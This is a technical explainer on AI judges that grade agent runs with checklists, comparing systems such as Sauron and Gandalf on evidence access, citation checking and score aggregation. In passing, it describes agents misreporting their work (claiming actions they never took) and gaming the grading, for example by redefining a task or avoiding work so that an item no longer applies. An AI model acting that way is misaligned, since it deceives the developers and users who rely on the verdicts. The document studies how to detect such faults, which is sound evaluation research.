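*BankerToolBench* describes text extraction as fundamentally unable to verify formulas. Yet Archipelago and Gandalf had similar error rates, 14.5% and 15.4%, on items that require tracing a value from one place to another. Perhaps few of these verdicts depend on a formula. A judge can also be right without seeing the decisive evidence, for example if it assumes that a correct total comes from a working formula.

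Archipelago had looked much more accurate on its own benchmark. Vidgen and colleagues compared its verdicts with 747 expert labels and found that 98.5% of the verdicts were correct. But 422 of that benchmark's 480 tasks require only a message, and the average task has four checklist items. Archipelago's accuracy on short messages was a poor predictor of its accuracy on complex spreadsheets and slides.

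Archipelago's results also depended heavily on the model. With GPT-5.4, its unmet F1 fell to 0.765, while Gandalf's rose to 0.892. Switching models added about 238 false alarms each time Archipelago graded the set, but only 44 for Gandalf. A stricter model may be more likely to treat missing evidence as failure, which would cause more false alarms when the judge can inspect less.

### When the evidence isn't in a file

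The gap between Gandalf and Archipelago was much larger on a second set of 24 runs, from a personal-productivity environment called OpenClaw. The agents used messaging, calendar and booking tools to manage schedules, contact people and make plans. The set has 396 items, about 60% unmet. Dücker and colleagues haven't released the set, so other researchers can't repeat the test.

| Judge | Wrong verdicts | Unmet F1 | Cost |
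|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 5.3% | 0.955 | $7.68 |
| AutoRubric | 7.6% | 0.934 | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 19.8% | 0.827 | $12.12 |
| Archipelago | 21.8% | 0.842 | $1.53 |

Archipelago's error rate doubled because much of the evidence was no longer in documents. Sending a message or creating an appointment changes the state of an application, and an extract of changed files may not capture this change. Gandalf could query the applications' state through read-only tools.

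The kind of error Archipelago made supports this explanation. It wrongly rejected about 80 of the 160 items that were met, but wrongly accepted only about 6 that were unmet. Gandalf wrongly rejected about 6 met items. If a developer used Archipelago's verdicts to train an agent on such tasks, the agent would often lose credit for messages it had sent.

AutoRubric did well because the trace records both the call that sends a message and the tool's response. It cost less than a fifth as much as Gandalf here, but eight times as much on the banking tasks. Shorter checklists help explain the difference. An OpenClaw run has about 16 items and a banking task has about 100, so AutoRubric reads each OpenClaw trace far fewer times. The trace alone may be enough to grade office tasks that have short checklists and reliable tool responses.

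### Which part of the access matters

Dücker and colleagues built the best-performing judge, Gandalf, and they also chose its settings and wrote its guidance. The other systems used their own prompts without that guidance. They also differ from Gandalf in how they look for evidence and how many items they grade at once, so comparing whole systems can't show which difference caused the result.

The researchers tested Gandalf with the guidance and the extra data tools switched on and off in all four combinations. Unmet F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881, and none of the differences was large enough to distinguish from chance. The guidance did make the judge stricter, so it found more unmet items but also raised more false alarms.

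This null result may have occurred because the agents had already saved much of the market data and many of the filings in the folder that Gandalf inspected, and because many items state the expected value. A judge that reads "within 5% of $102.1 billion" doesn't need to look up the figure. The guidance and the data tools might matter more for items that don't state the expected value. In every version, Gandalf could still open the files and choose its own checks, so the experiment doesn't show what those two abilities contribute.

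RewardKit, a judge that another team developed at about the same time, offers some indirect evidence. Like Gandalf, it puts an agent in the task environment and lets it decide what to inspect. With each of four OpenAI models, RewardKit's unmet F1 on the banking set was within 0.012 of Gandalf's, and it cost 24% to 44% less. The judges' accuracy therefore probably comes from something they share, not from a feature unique to Gandalf.

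*AJ-Bench* isolates the effect of tools more directly, because the same model judges the same runs with and without them. The benchmark's developers replayed each agent's recorded actions on a fresh machine to recreate the final state, then let the judge explore it. On average, tools raised F1 by about 13 points for both models tested. The table shows the results for office documents, files and databases. These scores are for whole runs, so they aren't comparable with the item scores above.

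| Material | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| File folders | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |

Both models gained most on slides and least on databases. A likely reason is that a judge can't tell much about how a slide turned out from a list of clicks and keystrokes, whereas the trace usually includes both a database query and its result. The office sets are small, with only 24 runs for Word, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

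A stronger model can make up for some missing access. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 across the whole benchmark, ahead of GPT-5 mini with tools at 72.4 but behind DeepSeek with tools at 77.3. Tools may help less when the text already contains what the judge needs. You et al. compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains when the task was to predict human preferences.

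The form of the evidence matters too. In the office tasks, *AJ-Bench* compared screenshots with the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen that programs provide for tools such as screen readers. Screenshots alone worked best for Word documents. For slides, the tree alone did about as well as both together, and for spreadsheets the combination worked best.

Giving one judge all the evidence isn't always best either. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) reports that a judge given the trace and a judge given the final state missed different problems, and that a single judge given both missed more than the one given only the final state. A checklist writer can reduce this risk by naming the evidence for each item. In the invoice task, the judge would open the invoice folder and the spreadsheet for items 2 and 3, and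 the sent-mail folder for item 4. If the company also required the agent to get approval before sending the email, the checklist item for approval would name the trace.

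## Requiring evidence and checking it

A judge that can open every file may still cite the wrong file or misread the right one. Dücker and colleagues had Gandalf cite evidence for each verdict. A person can check these citations, but not for thousands of items, so some newer judges check each citation before they accept a verdict.

### Three ways a citation can fail

A citation supports a verdict only if its source exists, says what the judge claims, and settles the item. Item 2 of the invoice task asks whether the spreadsheet includes every March invoice. A judge could wrongly mark it as met with any of these citations:

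| Question | Citation for item 2 | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A log file with the line "all March invoices entered" | There is no such file |
| Does it say what the judge claims? | The largest supplier's row, as proof that its total includes four invoices | The row shows 7,500 but not which invoices went into it |
| Does it settle the item? | Three invoices for 2,500, 2,900 and 2,100, which add up to the 7,500 in the spreadsheet | All of this is true, but the folder contains a fourth invoice |

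A program can detect the missing log file by trying to open it. The last failure is harder to detect because every statement in the citation is correct.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often citations fail when models answer medical questions. Fourteen models answered 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and had to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. A program then looked for each quotation in the section the model cited.

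Even this simple search has to allow for small differences. Only 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the source character for character. Another 24% matched once the program ignored differences such as capitalization and allowed an ellipsis. The remaining 31% failed even the looser test. Larger models rarely had this problem, and all of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed.

Genuine quotations often supported only part of a claim. Opus 5 attached one to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. In one answer, it advised a daily dose of aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation gave the dose and not the week. Most of the other shortfalls also occurred because the claim contained a detail that the quotation lacked. Opus 5 had usually read the right material but quoted too little of it. When another model searched the sections Opus 5 had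 read, it found enough support to raise the share of fully supported claims to 85.1%.

A model decided whether each quotation supported its claim, and its decisions agreed well with those of two human annotators (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). The error rates show that a program that only confirms that each quotation appears in its source would miss most of the mistakes. They come from medical answers, so they don't show how often judges of agents make the same mistakes.

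A program can also check whether a verdict is consistent with the judge's reading of the evidence. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) accepts "supported" only if the judge rated at least one passage as supporting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and reported that the evidence covers the whole claim. Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". This rule catches verdicts that contradict the judge's assessment, but it doesn't catch errors in the assessment itself. For example, a judge that overlooked the fourth invoice would report full coverage and pass the check.

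### A sound record for the missing invoice

A sound record for item 2 makes separate claims, each with a location where someone can check it:

| Claim | Source | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The largest supplier has four March invoices, for 2,500, 2,900, 2,100 and 900 | The complete listing of the invoice folder, and the four files | Read the supplier, date and amount in every file |
| The spreadsheet gives this supplier's total as 7,500 | The supplier's cell in the final spreadsheet | Compare the exact value |
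| The total matches the first three invoices and is 900 short of all four | The amounts above | Add them up |
| No other row includes the 900 | The other rows and the invoices for those suppliers | Compare each total with its invoices |

The verdict is unmet, because the spreadsheet omits the invoice of 31 March.

The last claim is easy to forget. If the agent had entered the 900 under a misspelt supplier name, the spreadsheet would still include every March invoice, so item 2 would pass. Items 1 and 3 would fail because the supplier would have two rows and the wrong total.

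The two verdicts also need different amounts of evidence. One missing invoice is enough to mark item 2 as unmet. To mark it as met, the judge has to account for every March invoice in the folder, so the record must show that the listing was complete.

Even a record like this doesn't prove that the judge relied on it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that confirmed an agent had sorted its files correctly but still failed the run. A tester can check for this by changing the decisive fact and seeing whether the verdict changes. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test on a judge that decides whether an answer breaks a professional code of ethics. When the relevant rule was replaced with one from another profession's code, 91.3% of the "violation" verdicts became "no violation". For item 2, a tester could change the date on the 900 invoice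 to 1 April. The spreadsheet would then be complete, and the judge should mark the item as met.

### How Sauron checks its evidence

Sauron, an agentic judge, builds these checks into its grading. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe its procedure:

1. **Group the items.** A small model puts items that probably need the same evidence into groups of up to 12. It also writes a short guide to the run, which can direct the search but can't serve as evidence.
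2. **Query the trace and the final state.** For each group, a model called the investigator requests small pieces of the record, such as one tool call, one stored value or one part of a spreadsheet. A search returns at most 20 matches by default.
3. **Submit claims.** The investigator gives each claim an evidence type and a location. There are 12 types, including a value in the final state, the order of two events and a disagreement between the trace and the final state.
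4. **Check the claims.** A program retrieves the source from the stated location. If the claim concerns an exact fact, such as a stored value or the order of two events, the program makes the comparison itself. Otherwise a separate model call receives only the claim and the cited passage, and decides whether the passage fully supports the claim.
5. **Check the verdict.** The investigator proposes met or unmet and names the claims that support it. A final check accepts the verdict only if those claims have passed and are sufficient.
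6. **Close the remaining items.** If the investigator runs out of time or calls, Sauron marks the unresolved items as unmet and adds a note that evidence is missing.

When a claim fails, the investigator receives the reason and can revise the claim. Sauron saves both accepted and rejected claims, so a reviewer can trace how it reached a verdict.

In one example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replies that it has updated the report. One checklist item is whether the Amazon total in the report matches the account data. The investigator finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the data that the agent retrieved during the run. It submits both figures with their locations, and the item is unmet because they don't match. A grader who read only the report would miss the error, because the correct figure appears only in the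 trace.

In the same example, a program can confirm the exact claim that the stored savings goal is $20,000 by reading the value. A claim that the agent emailed the report fails because Sauron can't retrieve the cited source.

The investigator doesn't see the whole trace, so an empty search result doesn't prove that something never happened. Before Sauron accepts a claim that the agent never used a certain tool, a program checks all the recorded tool calls. Sanayei and colleagues withheld the investigator's earlier reasoning from the model that checks passages so that the investigator's conclusions wouldn't influence the check.

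Some of the checks are weaker than they sound. For stored text, the program also accepts a value that merely contains the expected words, so "not paid" could pass when the expected value is "paid". Substring matching causes the same problem in exact-match grading.

For an item about "every" or "all", Sauron requires evidence that covers the whole set before it accepts "met". A separate model call checks this coverage, but by default only in groups of eight or more checklist items. The invoice checklist has six, so item 2 wouldn't trigger the call. A team with short checklists would need to lower the threshold to get this check.

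Marking unresolved items as unmet prevents an agent from passing without evidence, but it can also fail correct work that the judge didn't finish checking. The note about missing evidence lets a developer tell these cases apart from proven failures.

### Sauron against four other judges

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a personal assistant, for example by auditing a user's subscriptions. Two people graded each of the 2,586 items and agreed on 95% of them. A senior annotator settled the rest. About 30% of the items were unmet.

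The table compares five judges that all used GPT-5.6 Sol. Process items concern what the agent did, such as whether it consulted a particular account, while outcome items concern its reply, its files and the final state.

| Judge | Evidence it could inspect | Unmet F1, all items | Process items | Outcome items | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trace | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | $298 |
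| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes to the final state | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 | $2,058 |
| AutoRubric | The agent's reply | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trace | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.46 | $235 |

Sauron gave 65 wrong verdicts and Gandalf gave 121, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Sauron also cost 23% less, mainly because its small queries let it read fewer than half as many tokens. It had the highest F1 with all eight models that Sanayei and colleagues tried, but its average lead over Gandalf was only 0.03. With Claude Sonnet 5, the two gave almost the same number of wrong verdicts, 144 and 148.

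The judges didn't all have the same evidence. Sanayei and colleagues ran Gandalf and AutoRubric with their default settings, which left out the trace, putting both at a disadvantage on process items. AutoRubric was given the trace in the earlier tests but only the agent's reply here. On outcome items, where the trace should matter less, Sauron's lead over Gandalf shrank from 0.07 to 0.03.

### Planted faults and real ones

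To test judges on known failures, Sanayei and colleagues built 637 pairs of runs, each made up of a run with a planted fault and a clean version of the same run. There were 13 kinds of fault, with 49 pairs for each. For one kind, they deleted a tool call the agent had needed to make, and for another, they added a claim about something the agent had never done. Each pair came with one checklist item about the behaviour in question.

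This time Gandalf and AutoRubric also received the full trace. In the table, detection is the share of faulty runs that the judge graded correctly, and false alarms are clean runs that it graded wrongly.

| Judge | Faults detected | False alarms | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| AutoRubric with trace | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Gandalf with trace | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | $0.07 |
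| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | $0.24 |
| Gandalf, default | 52% | 43% | $0.67 |
| AutoRubric, default | 51% | 68% | $0.02 |

Gandalf and AutoRubric did much better with the trace, but they still missed many conflicts between the trace and the final state. In one kind of fault, a tool reported that it had saved a value, but the final state didn't contain it. Sauron graded every pair of clean and faulty runs correctly for this fault. Gandalf with the trace gave more wrong verdicts on the clean runs than right ones on the faulty runs, even though it could inspect both the trace and the final state. Having the evidence wasn't enough, because the judge also had to compare the two.

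AutoRubric couldn't inspect the final state, so its failure on these pairs reveals little about its reasoning. When Sanayei and colleagues moved a tool call to after the agent's final reply, AutoRubric graded every pair correctly, while Sauron's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by only 69 percentage points. Perhaps a wrong order is easier to notice when the grader can see the whole trace.

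Planted faults are easier to find than real ones, partly because the checklist item points the judge to the right behaviour. TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 traces in which people have marked 841 real errors, is a harder test. The judge receives 21 general error categories and has to find where each kind of error occurs, without access to the final state. Sauron identified both the location and the category of 44% of the errors in an average GAIA trace, but only 10% in an average SWE-bench trace. Gandalf identified 25% and 6%, though Sauron cost nearly twice as much. The 97% detection rate therefore applies to specific questions about known kinds of failure, and a judge that has to discover errors without such questions will find far fewer.

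### Where the accuracy comes from

Sanayei and colleagues also removed parts of Sauron one at a time and measured the effect on 860 verdicts. The complete system had an unmet F1 of 0.96.

| Change | Effect on unmet F1 | Cost compared with the complete system |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the trace | −0.15 | 100% |
| Whole trace in the prompt instead of queries | +0.01 | 303% |
| No model check of claims | −0.03 | 66% |
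| No mechanical comparisons | 0.00 | 101% |
| Neither kind of claim check | −0.03 | 60% |
| A separate session for each item | −0.01 | 163% |

Most of Sauron's accuracy comes from its access to the trace, and checking the claims adds a smaller gain. Using small queries instead of putting the whole trace in the prompt cuts the cost by two thirds but doesn't improve accuracy.

The test set exaggerates the importance of the trace. Of the 860 verdicts, 354 are on runs from the planted-fault test, where many faults are visible only in the trace. In the 100 ordinary runs, only 16% of the items are about the agent's process. Losing the trace would probably do less harm on a checklist about finished files.

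The model check accounts for the whole 0.03 gain from checking claims. Without mechanical comparisons, Sauron sent exact claims to the model check, which handled them well. The set also contained few such claims. The comparisons hardly affect the cost, so there is little reason to leave them out. They might matter more on a task like the invoices, where most of the evidence is amounts and dates.

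The experiment doesn't measure the value of requiring evidence, because even with both claim checks switched off, the investigator had to cite a source that Sauron could retrieve. The final check also still tested whether the cited claims supported the verdict. A judge without any of these requirements might do considerably worse.

A team with a small budget should therefore give the judge the trace and the final state before it pays for a second model to check each claim. This check raises the cost by about half, which may be worthwhile if the verdicts serve as training rewards, since an agent trained on wrong verdicts can learn the wrong behavior. It won't correct every error. Sauron and the human graders disagreed on 65 verdicts, almost always because they read the item differently, not because the evidence was wrong.

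### Fixing the checklist and checking quotations

RULERS, a system for grading essays and other texts, checks quotations more simply and also prevents changes to the checklist. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) have a model turn a written rubric into 20 checklist items, each with a rule about the evidence it needs. A program then computes the checklist's *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The judge uses the same locked checklist for every text.

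For the invoice task, a developer could publish the hash before any agent starts, so that anyone could later confirm that nobody had rewritten an item after seeing a run. The hash doesn't ensure that the judge interprets an item the same way each time, or that the item is good.

RULERS numbers the sentences of the text, and the judge must give a sentence number with each quotation. A program checks that the quoted words appear in that sentence. This shows that the quotation is genuine, but not that it justifies the score.

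Not every item can rest on a short quotation, so RULERS distinguishes four types:

- A specific point, such as a grammar error, needs a quotation from one sentence.
- A point about organisation or argument needs a supporting passage from a paragraph.
- A judgement about the whole text, such as its tone, needs a short explanation and representative passages.
- An item that no quotation can fully justify receives lower confidence or goes to a person for review.

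The last type is useful for grading agents too. If an item asks whether an email is polite, the judge can quote the email, but people may still disagree about the answer.

RULERS gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points instead of a yes or no. It uses 200 texts with human scores to convert the item scores into an overall score on the human scale. Hong and colleagues removed the evidence requirement and measured how well the final scores still agreed with people's, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

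| Dataset | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, argumentative essays | 0.708 ± 0.006 | 0.683 ± 0.041 |
| SummHF, summaries | 0.398 ± 0.031 | 0.374 ± 0.026 |
| DREsS, essays by learners of English | 0.529 ± 0.020 | 0.509 ± 0.022 |
| WebNLG, descriptions of structured data | 0.614 ± 0.029 | 0.561 ± 0.032 |

Agreement was lower without evidence on all four datasets, but the standard-error ranges overlap each time, so no single result shows a clear effect. On ASAP 2.0, the drop is smaller than the standard error of the lower score. That standard error is also about seven times as large as the full system's, which would be surprising if both versions had graded the same 7,421 essays. The version without evidence may have graded far fewer.

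All four results dropped, which makes some benefit plausible. The experiment removed both the request for quotations and the program that checked them, so it can't show which one helped. It used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The study's other judges were GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, and all of these models are old by late 2026. Newer models might gain less from having to quote, or they might gain more because they choose better quotations.

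### Certificates that others can rerun

Agent-as-a-Verifier, the system that found the faulty eigenvalue function, saves its checks so that someone else can rerun them. Sun and colleagues call this record a *certificate*. It contains the requirements, the result of each check and what is needed to repeat it, such as a test program and its input. For item 2, the certificate would include the program that adds up the invoices, copies of the files it read and its output.

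The system divides the work between six model roles so that no model can award a pass by itself:

1. One model breaks the agent's work into claims before any checks run.
2. Another lists what the finished task must satisfy. It receives the task and a description of the starting environment, but not the agent's report or its work. An agent that processed only three invoices therefore can't redefine the task to suit its result.
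3. A critic attacks the list from both sides. It looks for a failed result that would meet every requirement, and for a correct result that would break one.
4. Three more models choose a check for each requirement, run it and review the outcome.
5. A program combines the reviewed results by fixed rules.

Each requirement specifies whether the trace is enough evidence or the final state has to confirm that the requirement was met. For example, the tool message "spreadsheet saved" can show that the agent tried to save the file, but not what the file contains.

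The program can return five verdicts. *Verified* means every check succeeded with conclusive evidence, and *supported* means some evidence was weaker. *Partial* means some checks were impossible but the rest succeeded. *Refuted* requires conclusive evidence against a mandatory requirement, and *unverified* covers the remaining cases, such as a check that crashed. Sauron would mark an item as unmet if it couldn't finish checking it, while this system reports that uncertainty in its verdict.

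The 36 tasks on which the system beat a trace-only grader were part of a larger test. Sun and colleagues used the verdicts to choose the best of five attempts on each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. On the other 53 tasks, all five attempts had the same result. Of all 89 tasks, the system succeeded on 80, counting ties for first place, and the trace-only grader succeeded on 74. A version of that grader using a different model had reached about 78, only about two fewer than the system.

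The scoring also rewards ties. If the system had ranked all five attempts equally on every task, it would have received full credit on all 36. Someone who needs a single answer would have to break each tie, so the 80 is an upper limit on how often the system would have picked a passing attempt.

In a second experiment, the agent received the results of the checks while it was still working, so it could correct its mistakes. It solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, and 45 of 50 tasks in CyberGym, a security benchmark, up from 37. But the checks made these runs much slower, and Sun and colleagues didn't test whether an agent without the checks would have improved with the same extra computing.

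A certificate can still be wrong if its evidence comes from the agent being graded. In one task, the agent had to rank documents by their similarity to a query and save the fifth, but it got the ranking wrong. With GPT-5.6 Luna in all six roles, the system used the agent's ranking as the reference, found that the saved document matched it, and verified the run. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, the system established only what the agent had recorded and saved, and returned "partial".

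The stronger model sometimes made this mistake too. In a database-recovery task, both models verified a failed run because they checked the result against the database that the agent had repaired. A judge would make the same mistake in the invoice task if it checked the emailed total only against the spreadsheet. Rerunning that check would repeat the error.

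## Combining the answers into pass or fail

Whether a run passes can depend on the rule for combining the item verdicts. The invoice run meets four of the six items, or 67%, so it passes if the rule requires at least 60% and fails if the rule requires every item.

### The rules and what they reward

In the table, *vᵢ* is 1 if item *i* is met and 0 if not, *wᵢ* is the item's weight, and *n* is the number of items.

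| Rule | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items met | Σ*vᵢ* / *n* | Meeting many items, whichever they are |
| Weighted share | Σ*wᵢvᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ* | Meeting the items with the most weight |
| Pooled share (DRFR) | Items met in all tasks / items in all tasks | Doing well on tasks with long checklists |
| Threshold | Pass if the score is at least τ | Reaching τ, and nothing beyond it |
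| All items required | Pass if *v₁* × *v₂* × … × *vₙ* = 1 | Complete work only |
| Required items plus a score | Pass if every required item is met; the weighted share of the rest is a separate score | The essentials first, then quality |
| Weighted tree | Score of a branch = weighted average of the scores one level below it | Progress on each major part |
| Final model call | None | Whatever the model considers important |

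Weights let an author decide which items matter most. *BankerToolBench* gives 1 point to an item that is nice to have, 3 to a minor one, 5 to a major one and 10 to a critical one. On that scale, item 1 of the invoice checklist might be worth 3 points, item 5 might be worth 5, and the others 10 each. The met items would total 28 of 48 points, or 58%, so the run would now miss the 60% threshold.

The pooled share measures an agent's record on a whole benchmark, so it can't be used to decide whether a single run passes. Qin and colleagues introduced it as the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR. Suppose an agent meets 4 of 6 items on the invoice task and 90 of 100 on a banking task. Its pooled share is 94/106, or 89%, but the average of its two task scores is 78%, because the average counts both tasks equally. Zhou and Tan's AutoChecklist reports both figures. *FinFIRST* (2026),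 a benchmark of 123 financial questions, reports three results from the same verdicts: the share of all 701 items met, the weighted share, and the share of questions with every item met.

A threshold turns any of these scores into a pass or fail. *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for expert-written tests, gives each task its own threshold. On a short checklist, different thresholds can have the same effect. Six equally weighted items allow only seven possible scores, so every threshold from 51% to 66% requires passing at least four items.

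A tree averages the items within each branch, then averages the branches. The invoice checklist could have three equally weighted branches: the spreadsheet (items 1 to 3), the email (items 4 and 5) and the original invoices (item 6). Their scores are 1/3, 1 and 1, so the run gets 78%. Grouping also changes the weight of each item, so item 6 now accounts for a third of the score and item 2 for a ninth.

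A model can read the items in a final call and give one overall result, as in the last step of Auto-Eval Judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this *implicit aggregation* and calls a weighted sum *explicit aggregation*. Implicit aggregation doesn't require anyone to choose weights, but there is no way to look up afterwards how much each item counted.

### How three benchmarks choose

APEX-Agents, the benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, requires an agent to meet every item to pass a task. Its experts wrote between 1 and 10 items per task and included only what was essential. When Vidgen and colleagues published it in January 2026, the best agent passed 24.0% of tasks but met an average of 39.5% of the items per task. They report the second figure too, because a training signal that rewards partial progress can be more useful than a pass or fail.

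The all-items rule can give a pass rate close to that of an overall judgement. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents with about eight items per task, also has a judge that gives one verdict on the whole run. The share of runs that met every item differed from that judge's pass rate by about 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, but the two methods may have passed different runs.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted tree. An agent has to replicate one of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a single paper can have over a thousand yes/no items. The weight of each item or branch reflects its importance relative to its neighbours, not its difficulty. An item's share of the final score is its share of its own branch, multiplied by that branch's share of the branch above, and so on up to the top.

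The PaperBench items check whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, and whether it reproduced the paper's results. The results alone would settle whether the replication worked, but Starace and colleagues included the other two kinds of item to give credit for partial progress. An agent can therefore earn points for code that never produces a result. In 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full benchmark and 43.4% on a version that graded only the code, and its scores on the two versions correlated at just 0.48.

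HealthBench, the benchmark of medical conversations, has positive and negative points. Physicians gave each item between −10 and +10 points. An item with negative points describes a fault, so a "yes" on that item costs the model points. The score is

points for all items answered "yes" / sum of the positive points,

and scores below 0 become 0. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example in which a patient with haemophilia keeps bleeding and their blood pressure is dropping:

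| Item | Points available | Points received |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to tell the user to call for emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 |

The reply gets −3 of 25 points, or −12%, which becomes 0. It would have scored 28% if it had mentioned emergency help near the end, and 68% if it had put the call at the start. Because the two items overlap, this omission lowers the score a lot, which may be appropriate in an emergency.

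Researchers apply the lower limit of zero at different points. Ravichandran and colleagues apply it to each reply. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) allows negative scores for single conversations, and *InclusionMed* (2026) limits only the final average on a newer version, HealthBench Professional. Two replies with scores of −12% and 68% would average 34% under the first method and 28% under the other two. Published scores are comparable only if the researchers treated negative results the same way.

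### How judge errors add up

Under the all-items rule, a single false alarm fails a perfect run. Suppose that every item is truly met and that the judge raises a false alarm on each one with probability *f*, independently of the others. It gets one item right with probability 1 − *f*, so it gets all *n* right, and passes the run, with probability

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The table uses the six invoice items, the average of 26 items per run in the test of Sauron, and the median of 104 in Dücker and colleagues' banking tasks.

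| Items | Perfect runs that pass, *f* = 0.05 | Perfect runs that pass, *f* = 0.01 | Highest *f* at which 90% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 94% | 1.7% |
| 26 | 26% | 77% | 0.4% |
| 104 | 0.5% | 35% | 0.1% |

A judge that is good enough for a short checklist can therefore be useless for a long one. In Vidgen and colleagues' test, the judge wrongly failed 4 of 212 met items, or 1.9%. With four items per task, it would pass about 93% of runs that met every item. Gandalf's error rate and unmet F1 on the banking items imply that it wrongly fails about 7% of met items. If its errors were independent, it would pass fewer than one in a thousand such runs with 104 items. *BankerToolBench* avoids this problem by grading with weights.

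Now suppose that one item is truly unmet and the judge misses it with probability *m*. The run passes only if the judge misses that item and raises no false alarm on the others, which has probability

*m*(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹.

With six items, *m* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.05, this is 15%. Fewer faulty runs pass a longer checklist, but only because false alarms fail more of them. With 104 items and the same error rates, hardly any run passes, faulty or perfect, so the verdict carries almost no information. Comparing the judge with people can help correct a pass rate over many runs, but it can't show which individual verdicts are wrong.

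However, errors are rarely independent. A judge that misreads one column of a spreadsheet may wrongly fail every item that relies on it. This concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs, so more perfect runs pass. Suppose the 104 items form 26 groups of four, and the judge gets either all four items in a group right or all four wrong. With *f* = 0.01, the share of perfect runs that pass rises from 35% to 77%, as if there were only 26 items. Whatever the pattern of errors, the share is between 1 − *nf* and 1 − *f*, which is between 70% and 95% for six items and *f* = 0.05.

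Clustering also lets more faulty runs pass, because two items that rely on the same evidence offer little more protection than one. Items 2 and 3 of the invoice checklist are both unmet because of the same missing invoice. If the judge wrongly marked each one as met with an independent probability of 0.2, it would get both wrong 4% of the time. But a judge that overlooks the invoice of 31 March will probably get both items wrong, so the true figure could be close to 20%.

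Task verdicts can also be more accurate than the simple formula suggests. The OpenComputer judge answered 92.2% of items correctly. If its errors were independent, it would have answered every item correctly on 57% of runs, but it got 79% of the task verdicts right. Errors clustering in the same runs may explain part of the difference. A wrong answer also doesn't change the verdict if another item already fails the run.

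A threshold tolerates more judge errors but also more faults in the work. Suppose a checklist has 104 equally weighted items, the pass threshold is 90%, and the judge wrongly marks 5% of met items as unmet (*f* = 0.05). About 98% of perfect runs then pass, but so do about 97% of runs that miss one essential item, even when the judge correctly marks that item as unmet.

### When one fault costs several items

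Overlapping items can change a verdict even when the agent's work doesn't change. Adding the seventh invoice item, which checks the emailed total, lowers the faulty run's share of items met from 67% to 57%, so the run now fails the 60% threshold. If the author instead counted items 2, 3 and 7 as one item, met only when all three are met, the score would be four out of five, or 80%. Grouping counts the mistake only once, but a run that gives the finance manager the wrong figure still shouldn't pass, so the score alone can't decide the verdict.

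Past runs can help an author find overlapping checklist items. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) compared five criteria for reasoning across 210 attempts and found correlations between 0.45 and 0.74. A high correlation is a reason to reread the two items, but it is not enough on its own to justify deleting one, because a capable agent may do well on quite different requirements.

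Some items make sense only if another is met. Zhuge and colleagues' stricter DevAI score counts such an item as met only when its prerequisite is also met. If item 5, which compares the email with the spreadsheet, depended on item 3 in this way, the invoice run would get three out of six, or 50%. This removes credit for agreeing with a wrong number, but it adds another penalty for the same missing invoice. To count each fault once, a checklist author can leave the dependent item out of the score when its prerequisite fails.

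### Items that don't apply or have no answer

An item that doesn't apply should count toward neither the items met nor the total. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, has 93 items that apply to every task and 36 that apply only under certain conditions, and it adjusts the weights to the items that apply. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) divides 100 points equally among the applicable items. In one case, seven items applied, and the model scored 35.7 by meeting one and partly meeting three. Adding three items that didn't apply and counting them as unmet would have cut the score to 25.

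The condition that decides whether an item applies should depend on the task or its environment, not on a choice the agent makes. Otherwise an agent could raise its score by avoiding the work that makes the item apply.

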